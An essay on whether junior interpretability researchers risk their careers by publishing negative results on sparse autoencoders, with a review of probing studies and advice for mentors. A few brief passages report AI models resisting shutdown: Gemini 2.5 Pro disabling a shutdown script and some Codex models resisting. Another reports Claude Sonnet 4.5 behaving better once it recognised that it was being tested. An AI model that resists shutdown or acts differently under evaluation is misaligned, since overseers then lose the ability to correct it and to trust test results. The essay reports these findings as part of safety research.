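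Early-career authors who stayed in research also kept less senior and less productive collaborators than similar authors did. This could be the most serious loss for a fellow, since her senior collaborators are also her referees.

However, authors who had made an honest mistake were less likely to leave than those who had committed misconduct or plagiarism. Memon and colleagues also found no clear difference between the later collaborators of authors who had made honest mistakes and those of similar authors. Mistakes accounted for only about a quarter of the retractions. Ruth would be reporting only a weak comparison, and she would report it herself, so her risk should be well below even that of authors who had made honest mistakes. But a fellow who sees a young colleague leave after a retraction may not ask why the paper was retracted.

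### Machine learning reviewers

Nobody seems to have run Chopra and colleagues' experiment on machine learning reviewers. According to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), the field's conferences had no clear place for papers that challenge earlier ones. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest of these conferences, do let authors choose "Negative Results" as a contribution type. There seem to be no published acceptance rates for each type, so it isn't clear whether the label helps or hurts a paper's chances of acceptance.

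Reviewers' preferences may soon depend partly on the AI systems they use. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that AI had written 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. It suggests that a reviewer, human or machine, who has learned only from a literature in which over 85 percent of results are positive may be poor at recognizing failure. It hypothesizes that data on failures would help AI reviewers detect methodological errors and implausible claims. This is plausible but untested, and it leaves open how such a reviewer would treat a sound negative result. An AI reviewer might have picked up the usual preference for positive results, or it might be fairer than a tired human who skims the abstract for an impressive number. This would be easy to test by giving the same system thousands of papers with only the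 results switched.

### Is there an extra penalty for people like Ruth?

These penalties apply to negative results or failed findings in general. None of these studies measures whether authors with single-method records face an extra penalty. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare how much reporting a negative result instead of a positive one lowers the chance of publication for an author like Ruth and for an author with a varied record. If the chance falls from 57 to 43 percent for both, there is no extra penalty. If it falls to 38 percent for Ruth only, the extra penalty is 5 percentage points.

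A researcher who had promoted SAEs and then reported that they were no better than a probe might not lose more standing than a sceptic who reported the same result. Reviewers might think less of her, or they might trust her more because she knows how to train SAEs properly and had good reason to want them to do well. A sceptic who had never trained an SAE would have to convince reviewers that the test gave the method a fair chance.

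The closest evidence comes from Chopra and colleagues, who also varied whether professors or PhD students had done the study. The economists expected journals to accept fewer papers by PhD students, even though they didn't think those papers were worse. But the additional penalty for a null result was about the same for both groups. So reviewers may not be harder on a negative result because its author is junior, although this comparison doesn't show whether a single-method record matters, since PhD students and professors can both have one.

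Even an equal penalty would hurt Ruth more than it would hurt a professor with 60 papers, who can wait two years for a journal to accept a negative one and hardly notice. Ruth has two papers and is applying for jobs now. If her third is still under review when an employer reads her application, it may count for very little.

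## What happened when sparse autoencoders lost ground?

Between 2023 and 2026, several groups found that SAEs did no better than simpler tools at detecting or changing a concept that a researcher had chosen in advance. SAEs kept a better reputation for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Some of the people who reported these results had built or studied SAEs themselves, including fellows in Neel Nanda's MATS stream. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent most of 2024 on the method. The fellows' paper is the closest real example of the one Ruth is hesitating to write.

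### A blog post from 2023

*Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a blog post by a fellow in the autumn 2023 MATS cohort, reported an early negative result. The fellow, who was mentored by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, had previously worked with models' raw activations and seems to have had no stake in SAEs. In a small experiment with film reviews and two small language models, the fellow trained one classifier on raw activations and another on SAE features to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier trained on SAE features did consistently worse.

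The fellow shared the code, openly wondered whether the result was a mistake, and dropped a plan to test SAEs for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). A reader who ran the code found a likely explanation. In one early layer, only the same two SAE features were active on every review, so the classifier had only two numbers to work with. In the last layers, hundreds of features were active, but the SAE still did worse. The experiment therefore gave some evidence about the SAEs of 2023, but much less about what a better one could do.

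The post doesn't seem to have become widely known. More than a year later, Kantamneni and colleagues remarked on how few negative results there were about SAEs on practical tasks. They knew of only two, both from 2024, and the post wasn't one of them. They may not have seen it, or may have thought the experiment too small to count.

### From a positive sprint to a negative paper

The study by Kantamneni and colleagues grew out of a two-week research sprint in Nanda's stream, on a project Nanda had proposed. The two lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, compared ordinary probes with SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on an SAE's features instead of the raw activations. In a blog post on their first results, covering about 60 datasets, they reported that SAE probes beat the baselines 27 percent of the time, and 35 percent of the time with fewer than 34 training examples.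 SAE probes also seemed to cope better with wrong labels. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

A few months later, after nearly doubling the number of datasets and tightening the tests, they no longer believed this. They put a notice at the top of the old post saying that their results were now "substantially more negative". If they had moved on after the sprint, the stream would have left an honest post in favour of SAEs with no correction.

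The full study used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. The team took activations from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and repeated the main tests on another model. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the yes and no examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. As baselines, they trained logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations.

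Comparing the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline could have misled the team, because someone who tries many SAEs and keeps the highest score will sometimes win by luck. So they imagined a practitioner with a set of methods, which they called a "quiver of arrows", who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on separate test data. They compared the test scores with and without SAE probes in the set. A score of 0.5 was equivalent to guessing, and 1 was a perfect classifier.

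Having an extra method to choose from can make a practitioner's results worse. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 on the validation data and 0.92 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.91. A practitioner who picks the method with the higher validation score will use the SAE probe and get 0.91 on the test data, instead of the 0.92 she would have gotten if logistic regression were her only option.

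When the team had plenty of balanced data, a practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This didn't surprise them, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. They had expected SAE probes to help when the data was poor, since a probe built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn noise. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets with the same answer for 95 percent of the examples, and sets with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of them.

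They also tested the probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the team translated the texts into French, the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and its score fell to 0.64.

### The win rate that rose and fell

SAE probes did best against the baselines when Kantamneni and colleagues let the probes use whole texts. At first, each probe used only the activations at the last token, the word or piece of a word at the end of the text, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. For 60 randomly chosen datasets, the team then took each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and the SAE win rate rose to 19.6 percent. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes using the same method, though on a single dataset.

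But the SAE probes now had the whole text, while the baselines still had only its last token. Anthropic had given its baseline the highest value of each raw activation, which works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues gave theirs an attention probe instead. If x_t is the list of activations at token t, the probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

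The probe learns v, which measures how strongly a token suggests the concept, and q, which determines how much weight the token gets. In a text of three tokens, for example, x·v might be −1, 3 and −1, and x·q might be 0, 2 and 0. The weights are then about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the score is about 2.1, a clear yes. A probe that uses only the last token would give −1, a no.

When the team added attention probes to the baselines and let each side choose between whole-text and last-token methods, the SAE win rate fell from 19.6 to 8.7 percent. That is a difference of only six or seven wins across 60 datasets, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, more than half of the apparent SAE advantage disappeared once the baselines could also use the whole text.

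The team also used SAEs to find flaws in two datasets, but then got similar results from logistic regression on the raw activations. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, an SAE feature for punctuation led the team to notice that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. In a well-known grammar dataset, another feature picked out ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical".

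When Kantamneni and Engels announced the paper online, they wrote that promising SAE results had repeatedly misled them, and that the improvements had disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win", but came to see a rigorous negative result as an important contribution.

Some of the team also had professional reasons to want SAEs to do well. Engels had co-written two papers that used SAEs to study how models represent information. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who advised the project, and Nanda, its senior author, had more at stake because between them they had helped design at least four of the eight SAE variants that the paper compared. The newer variants did slightly better at probing than the older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

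Kantamneni and colleagues published the paper at ICML 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which gave them a credential that the 2023 blog post could not have given. Engels later co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper on production probes for Gemini. Publishing a negative result clearly didn't keep Engels from working in the area, though one example can't show that negative results help careers.

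Online, one reader argued that even a perfect SAE might lose this comparison, so researchers who use SAEs to find unknown features shouldn't change their minds much. Another thought it unfair to test every concept at the same layer of the model, because a concept might have a clean SAE feature at a different layer. A defender of the study conceded that this could favour ordinary probes, but would have been surprised if it made a big difference. Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point and say it is not a wholesale critique of SAEs.

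### Google DeepMind changes direction

In March 2025, about a month after the paper appeared, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a similar result from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. The team had put even more into SAEs than the fellows had, and had released Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs that Kantamneni and Engels used for their main results. It published its negative result in an informal list of findings that it didn't think suited a paper.

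Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, even when they came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safeguards. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 SAE features fit that data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

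Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe too was significantly worse than the ordinary one on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

SAEs did help the team clean the data. They revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, which the team then removed. Smith and colleagues admit that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the ordinary probes might have relied on those differences if SAEs hadn't exposed them. They think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

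The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own experiment would not have been enough to justify this decision, but other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and there were few clear successes. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs. They were also pessimistic about transcoders, a related tool Ruth might otherwise have hoped to move to. But they didn't think SAEs were useless, and they kept using them to investigate puzzling behaviour in models.

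The two results are not independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this project and the fellows' paper. But the results show that senior researchers can report findings against a method they have spent years on. The calculation about Ruth's incentives implies that a senior researcher whose whole record rested on SAEs would stay silent. The DeepMind team had secure jobs and other projects, and Nanda was already well known, so the calculation may not apply to them. Or they may have cared more about being right than the calculation assumes.

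Nanda became blunter over the rest of the year. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he described SAEs as the biggest bet in his field, mechanistic interpretability, and said they had failed to live up to early expectations. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and many of them must have joined while SAEs were the most popular method.

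In December 2025 Nanda's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes its move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team would now choose a problem that mattered for safety, find a task that measured progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. It counted its 2024 SAE work among its mistakes and admitted to "significant tactical errors". It had spent months making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how much accuracy they needed to be useful. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much from the first half of that year.

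The team's favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activations during the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, SAEs did not beat this simple subtraction, despite the effort that had gone into them.

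### Partly random SAEs

The probing study and the DeepMind experiment both tested what SAEs are good for, so they did little direct harm to Ruth's paper, which proposed a better way to train them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, however, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned the measures that such papers rely on. Korznikov had helped introduce a new SAE design the year before.

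The team first made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, so it could check whether an SAE found the right ones. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. But three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best found only 43 percent. They mostly learned the common features and missed the rare ones.

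When every feature was equally common, the best design found nearly all of them. The other three found almost none, although those three would have looked respectable by the usual measure. SAEs can evidently work very well under the right conditions, but nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check the results against.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations but restricted how much they could learn. In some, each feature's direction stayed fixed at a random value. In others, it could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. In a third kind, the rule for when each feature responded was random and fixed. If the usual measures show that an SAE has learned something meaningful, these restricted SAEs should do badly on them. They did almost as well as the fully trained ones, as these scores show (higher is better).

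| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features that people can interpret | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that current measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their experiment doesn't show that SAE features are no better than random ones, because the SAEs whose directions could move had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. At that limit, a direction of length 1 still has a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With thousands of activations to work with, an SAE might learn a good deal within that limit.

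That still weakens Ruth's training paper, because readers now have less reason to believe that her more accurate SAEs have better features. She could run the same random baselines on her own SAEs, and an AI agent might do most of the work. If her method beat them by a clear margin, the paper would be stronger than before.

### The defence of SAEs

The best-known defence of SAEs accepts most of these findings. In their ICML 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that people have been testing SAEs on the wrong tasks. SAEs lose on tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start, such as finding texts about dogs or making a chatbot more sycophantic, but do well when she wants to find a concept she doesn't already know.

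Their evidence on known concepts includes a test of 500 concepts by another group, Wu and colleagues. Four baselines detected the concepts better than SAEs did, including one that just asked a language model whether the concept was present. Asking the model to mention a concept, or training it on examples, also steered it better than turning up an SAE feature.

Peng and colleagues think SAEs lose at detection because they reconstruct activations imperfectly, so their features contain less information than an ordinary probe gets from the activations directly. A probe with less information can still sometimes generalise better. Kantamneni and Engels hoped to find this benefit with SAEs, as did the DeepMind team, but neither group found it when they looked.

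A linear probe only helps someone who already knows what to look for. Suppose a newspaper wants to know what makes readers click on its headlines. A researcher can train an SAE on the headlines and find the features that best predict clicks. For each feature, a language model compares headlines that activate the feature strongly with headlines that don't, and describes the difference. This produces possible explanations that nobody had to think of beforehand. Anthropic has used a similar approach to find out what a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans the next line of a poem.

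The five defenders also have a stake in the argument, because they developed the method for generating hypotheses that they count as a success. They seem to have become slightly more optimistic about using sparse autoencoders to act on known concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still lists their 2025 draft under its original title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. In the published version, Peng and colleagues drop the second half of that title and note that results for known concepts are increasingly positive too, especially where cost matters.

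Their distinction fits what the critics found. In his talk, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for generating hypotheses he hadn't expected, but said they lost to simple tools when he roughly knew which concept he wanted. The case for discovery is less tested, though. Looking for flaws in a dataset is a discovery task, and Kantamneni and colleagues eventually matched the SAE with logistic regression there. But they had first found the flaws with an SAE, and confirming a discovery is easier than making one. The lead authors also suspected that their baseline would miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important pattern in the data.

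A language model that simply reads the data may also rival SAEs. One researcher reported online that searching text by meaning was a good baseline in a game where teams had to find a model's hidden goal. Language models have improved a great deal since SAEs had their early successes at discovery, so an AI agent that reads ten thousand headlines and suggests patterns should be harder to beat in late 2026 than in early 2025. If agents outperform SAEs at discovery too, the defenders' distinction will justify much less of the SAE literature.

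Ruth's flattery detector is the kind of task on which SAEs lost ground, because she knew from the start that she was looking for flattery. But she could use the same SAE and the same conversations to ask what triggers flattery. She might find that the chatbot flatters people more when they mention how long they have worked on something. To show that the SAE had helped, she would have to compare it with an agent that read the conversations directly.

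### Where SAEs stand in late 2026

SAEs have become a more specialised tool, but researchers are still publishing new designs, criticisms and applications. ICML has accepted both the fellows' negative paper and the position paper in favour of SAEs. Many people were drawn to SAEs by the hope that a somewhat better one would make most of what happens inside a model readable, and that hope has faded.

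It is harder to tell how much AI companies still use SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, called them a powerful tool for discovery. It credited them with helping to extract a model's hidden goal and with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. The team was still excited about SAE research aimed at finding evidence that a model was scheming, though it noted that many people already worked on this. Ten months have since passed, which is a long time in this field, and there seems to be little public information about how heavily laboratories have relied on SAEs in that time.

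Employers who investigate strange behaviour in models may well want to hire someone who can train and interpret SAEs. Far fewer employers are likely to want someone whose main achievement is making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, because DeepMind's team now regards its own work of that kind as a poor use of time.

### The same mentor before and after

Nanda's change of mind affected what he suggested to junior researchers. In late 2024 he proposed the SAE probing project to two of his fellows. In March 2025 his team still recommended SAE projects, as long as researchers tried to fix a known flaw instead of chasing better reconstruction scores. By December the team advised spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. It also told researchers that it would be much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models, which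 write out long chains of thought before they answer, than by studying SAEs.

When Nanda recruited for summer 2026, the choice of method depended on the problem. Someone who joins his stream now could easily leave without using an SAE, whereas someone who joined in 2024 was quite likely to leave with a paper about them. This compares one fellowship project and the team's public advice with a later call for applicants, so it can't show how the mix of projects in the stream changed.

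A mentor who has publicly explained why he moved on from SAEs can write a convincing letter for a former fellow who wants to do the same. But he has also told every employer who reads his posts that he thinks the field put too much into the method her papers use. So Ruth would be better off with such a mentor if she wanted to leave SAEs than if she wanted to keep working on them.

### How far the fellows went against their mentor

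Kantamneni and Engels showed that fellows can publish a strong result against a method their stream has worked on, and get it into a leading conference. But their conditions were unusually good, because their mentor had proposed the project and co-authored the paper. His team at DeepMind was studying the same question and announced a similar answer a month later. The fellows' result counted against a method he had helped develop, but it probably didn't contradict what he believed by the time they published.

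They also had support from outside the fellowship. Both were at MIT, and Max Tegmark, a senior researcher there, co-wrote the paper. Engels also had a national graduate fellowship and earlier papers. If Nanda had disliked the result, they could have asked Tegmark for a reference, whereas Ruth has only her mentor to ask.

Public cases like this one make fellows seem better supported than they are, because those without support are less likely to publish. Suppose ten fellows find that an SAE does no better than a probe, but only two have mentors who welcome the result. If those two publish and the other eight move on to other work, the published record will show two fellows, both well treated. The real numbers are unknown. Kantamneni and colleagues found few negative results in a large literature. That could be because people kept failures to themselves, because few people compared SAEs with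 strong baselines, or because SAEs seldom failed.

It is also unknown how fellows have fared under mentors who kept working on SAEs, or who dropped them without explanation. When Nanda's team announced its new approach, one commenter thanked him for writing about it and added that "Most people pivot quietly." The same commenter, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed the field's long commitment to the approach partly on "genius worship". Junior researchers are at a disadvantage when the people they defer to change their minds in private. If Ruth's mentor had stopped expecting SAEs to work and told no one, she could have spent her whole extension on the flattery paper.

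## How can mentors make it cheaper to change method?

Mentors can make it easier to change method mainly by planning for the change before a project starts. Suppose Ruth's mentor had asked her to find out what best detects flattery, and had told her to train a linear probe in her first week. She would now have experience with two methods, and her paper would still have been useful when SAEs fell out of favor. Several mentors have published similar advice, based on their own experience of supervising people. Nobody seems to have tested it in a controlled comparison, for example between streams that follow it and streams that don't.

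Mentors have little time, so any such practice has to be quick. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, MATS mentors meet each fellow for 30 minutes a week by default. That adds up to five hours over a ten-week program, so a practice that took two more hours per fellow would increase the time by 40 percent.

### Start from a problem

A fellow whose project is about a problem can replace her method and keep her data, her tests and most of what she has read. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team, describes a MATS project that continued through several changes of method this way. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when its training examples share a misleading cue that nobody can remove. They set themselves the task of stopping a model from learning such a cue when every example contained it, without changing the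 data.

Several of the team's ideas failed, including one that altered the training updates. They succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations. They also tried different datasets but kept the same task. If they had defined the project as a test of their first idea, it would have ended with a negative result. The team calls its account stylised, so the real project was probably messier.

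The mentor mainly has to spend time finding a good task, which is harder than handing over a method he knows. The team suggests asking whether success on the task would convince you that you had made progress on the underlying problem. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a careless test but miss every model that lies competently. Similarly, Ruth's mentor would have to check that her examples of flattery didn't all begin with "Great question".

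Mentors with other agendas give similar advice. Perez, who works at Anthropic and mentors fellows through the MATS and Astra programs, describes in *How I select alignment research projects* choosing a topic for its importance and letting experiments decide the method. When his group took up adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick), it was open to training the model differently, monitoring it in use or examining its internals.

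A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing projects for their expected impact steers people away from important science, and argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a good argument against making a fellow explain what her project will be useful for, but a weaker one against giving her a question to answer. Darwin, for example, had a question about species and used fossils, pigeons and barnacles to answer it.

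### Run the simple baseline first

If a fellow runs the strongest simple baseline before she builds anything, she may avoid spending weeks on a method that has no advantage over it. She also learns a second method. If Ruth had begun with a well-tuned probe, she could have carried on with it when the SAE did no better.

When fellows in Nanda's stream tested SAE probes against stronger baselines, much of the probes' apparent advantage disappeared. Nanda's team also judged a simpler method sufficient when it investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task. It first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, so the team saw no need to examine the model's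 internals. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) recommends much the same order for getting a language model to do something. He suggests typing 10 to 100 messages into a chat window, then putting examples in the prompt, then sampling several answers and keeping the best, and only then training the model on examples. He treats reinforcement learning as a last resort because it needs more computing power and more complicated code.

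This takes little of the mentor's time, but he may see his own method lose in the first week. If he objects that the test came too early, he may be right, since an untuned new method could lose now and win in a year. Nanda's team does want people to develop new methods, but for tasks where they have already tried the standard ones and found them inadequate.

Baselines also matter less when a project aims to explain something. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised through MATS, studied what a model learns when it is trained to reason at length. They simply compared the model's predictions before and after the training, word by word. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. The team didn't think comparing this measure with others was very important, because the finding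 was about the model and not the measure.

### Agree when to stop

Agreeing on a stopping point in advance limits the time a fellow can lose and lets her drop a method without seeming to give up. If Ruth and her mentor had agreed in week one that she would drop the SAE detector unless it was clearly ahead by week four, he would have had little reason to hold it against her when she dropped it.

Nanda's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. It advises people to set a time limit beforehand, talk to someone outside the project when the time is up, and extend the limit only once, again for a fixed period. In his talk, Nanda added that the next step can be another approach to the same problem.

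In a ten-week fellowship, even one extension leaves much less time to try another method. Perez estimates that writing a paper takes two to four weeks or more, with first papers at the longer end. If a fellow drops her method after two weeks and reserves four for writing, she has four weeks to make another method work. Extending the first trial by two weeks would halve that time.

The agreement should probably name an alternative as well as a date. Perez says researchers often get stuck on projects that make some progress, but too slowly to be worth continuing. He finds it easier to leave one when he is more excited about something else. He once spent about a fifth of his time on a side project, having a company write test questions for language models. Then he spent a weekend getting a language model to write them, ended up with hundreds of tests, and easily decided which project to drop.

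A mentor who agrees to a stopping rule has to say in advance what result would change his mind, and then stick to it. A MATS research manager, who supports fellows one to one, could hold the mentor and the fellow to the rule's date with little extra work.

Stopping rules can also end projects that would have succeeded. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, supervised a MATS project led by Christina Lu that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. They then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to track this character, which gave them concrete things to test, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey can explore like this because he has excellent judgment and early access to new models. A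 fellow might rely partly on her mentor's judgment, as Lu presumably did. But successes like this one are more likely to be cited as examples than projects in which fellows explored for two months and found nothing.

### Try more than one method

If a fellow spends a few days on each of two methods at the start, she learns what a later change would involve and has working code for both. One guide for newcomers to interpretability recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Two to four weeks is a large part of a ten-week program, but with AI agents a fellow might try two methods in her first week or two.

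Perez advises most junior researchers not to split their time between projects. He thinks someone new who works 20 hours a week on a project gets almost nothing done, because meetings, reading and learning the code take up the time. Working 30 hours leaves about 10 useful hours. By that rough estimate, a fellow who works 50 hours a week gets 30 useful hours from a single project, but only 5 from each of two.

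A researcher can try two methods within one project. Ruth could train a probe on Monday and load a public SAE on Thursday, using the same conversations, activations and test. She would then have to do most of the setup only once. If a method is too different to share that setup, Perez suggests talking to people about it and writing a two-page proposal before pausing the main project for a week to try it. In either case, the mentor has to give more early feedback on work that may never lead to a publication.

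Making it easier to switch methods could also lead everyone to the same one. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher* encourages newcomers to pivot quickly and to think of research outputs as products that the wider community wants. If all fellows followed that advice, many might use whatever method was fashionable. One critic of Perez complained that choosing quick, easy and much-discussed projects leads to mediocre work that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that his approach suits people who think promising agendas already exist and need more work, and that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects.

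### Write references about decisions

A reference is most useful to someone changing method if it describes abilities that carry over to the new one. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow who started with no PhD or formal research experience argues that earning a good reference from a mentor is a far better use of time during the program than applying for jobs. If so, a letter that treats the failure of a fellow's method as her own failure could do her a lot of harm.

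Perez has published a set of goals for his collaborators that is close to a scoring sheet. He gives 45 percent of the weight to how fast they carry out ideas, 25 percent to whether they get things to work, 20 percent to how well they direct the project, 5 percent to clear communication and 5 percent to everything else. He didn't write it as a template for letters, and it doesn't cover interpretability.

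Suppose a mentor used these weights to grade a fellow who deserved 9 out of 10 on everything, but gave her 3 for getting things to work because her method had failed. Her total would fall from 9 to 7.5. Some of that loss might be fair, since getting difficult ideas to work is a skill. The mentor should ask whether anyone else has made the method work on that task. If nobody has, he can infer little about her from the failure, and he should look at how she discovered that the method didn't work.

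A good letter for Ruth might report that she predicted the SAE would win by five points, that a probe matched it in week three, that she spent two days checking both for errors, and that she then proposed the next experiment herself. Her prediction and how she reacted when it was wrong could show an employer her judgment, the checks could show her rigor, and the proposal could show her independence, whether or not SAEs are any good.

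Independence is hard to assess if the mentor has made all the decisions. Perez says he often sets the direction for junior collaborators and so judges them more on how they carry it out. But he asks them to bring their own ranked list of next steps to each weekly meeting, which gives him some evidence of their independence. He also asks for short written updates after each full day of work. A mentor who kept such updates could write a specific recommendation letter in perhaps an extra hour.

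A candid letter might still look lukewarm next to an exaggerated one. One mentor complains that references, especially American ones, are so inflated that they are mostly useless unless the employer knows the writer. MATS Research recommends standardized mentor evaluations, which could make candid assessments easier to compare. Until these are in use, a candid letter will probably work best with employers who already trust the mentor.

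### Ruth's project plan, rewritten

Ruth originally planned to apply SAEs to flattery. Suppose she had ten weeks for the project and used a public SAE instead of training her own.

| | Original plan | Rewritten plan |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can SAEs detect flattery? | What best detects flattery in unfamiliar kinds of conversation? |
| Weeks 1–2 | Look for SAE features related to flattery | Build the test, train a linear probe, and ask a language model to judge the same replies |
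| Weeks 3–4 | Improve the SAE detector | Build the SAE detector and tune it for as many hours as the baselines |
| Baseline | Guessing | The better of the probe and the language model |
| Measure | Whichever suits the detector | Share of flattery caught when 1 percent of honest replies set off a false alarm |
| Stopping rule | None | Drop the SAE after week 4 unless it leads by at least 3 percentage points |
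| If the SAE wins | A paper on an SAE detector | A paper on the flattery that SAEs catch and simpler tools miss |
| If it doesn't | Possibly nothing | A paper on the best detector and where it fails, with the test data |

The test has to be large enough for a 3-point lead to mean something. Let b be the share of flattering replies that only the SAE catches, c the share that only the baseline catches, and n the number of flattering replies. The SAE's lead is b − c, and its standard error is

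$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If b is 6 percent and c is 3 percent, the lead is 3 points. With 200 flattering replies, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so the lead could easily be luck. With 2,000, it is about 0.7 points, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Ruth would need to check a sample of the labels herself. She should also tune the detectors on separate data, so that none gains from having seen the test.

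If Ruth dropped the SAE after week four, she would have six weeks left, perhaps four of them for writing. She could spend the other two studying the best detector's mistakes. Readers who already expected a probe to win might still be interested to learn that it caught praise for people's writing but missed agreement with their bad business plans.

If all the detectors did badly on unfamiliar conversations, she could publish the test and show what each one had mistaken for flattery. Whatever the result, an employer reading the title would see that she had worked on flattery, and would have to read further to learn which method she used.

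### When the mentor knows one method

The main objection to all this is that mentors supervise best the methods they know. If a fellow joined a stream to learn from an expert on SAEs and then moved to reinforcement learning, her mentor might no longer be able to tell when she was making a mistake.

Perez gives an example of a mistake Ruth's mentor might miss. Preference models score a chatbot's replies by how much people would like them, but the scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt. If Ruth showed her mentor a graph in which flattering replies to questions about poetry scored higher than honest replies to questions about tax, he might congratulate her. Someone who had used preference models would ask whether the prompts explained the difference.

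How much a mentor can help a researcher change method depends on how much of what the mentor teaches applies to other topics. *AGI safety career advice* calls alignment "mentorship-constrained" and tells inexperienced researchers to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. But it also suggests looking outside alignment, which makes sense only if much of what a good mentor teaches isn't specific to the topic. Nanda's team says its own skills transferred well when it moved beyond traditional interpretability, though a team that has just changed direction has an incentive to think so. Studies of scientists in other fields have produced conflicting results on whether protégés do better by staying close to their mentors' topics.

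Moving to an adjacent method avoids much of the difficulty of changing. A mentor who understands SAEs already knows how to collect activations and what can go wrong with them, so he can probably supervise work on linear probes with little preparation. Mentors can make this move too. After his team's work on SAEs, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". But adjacent methods can decline together, so a fellow who moved from SAEs to transcoders might soon have to move again.

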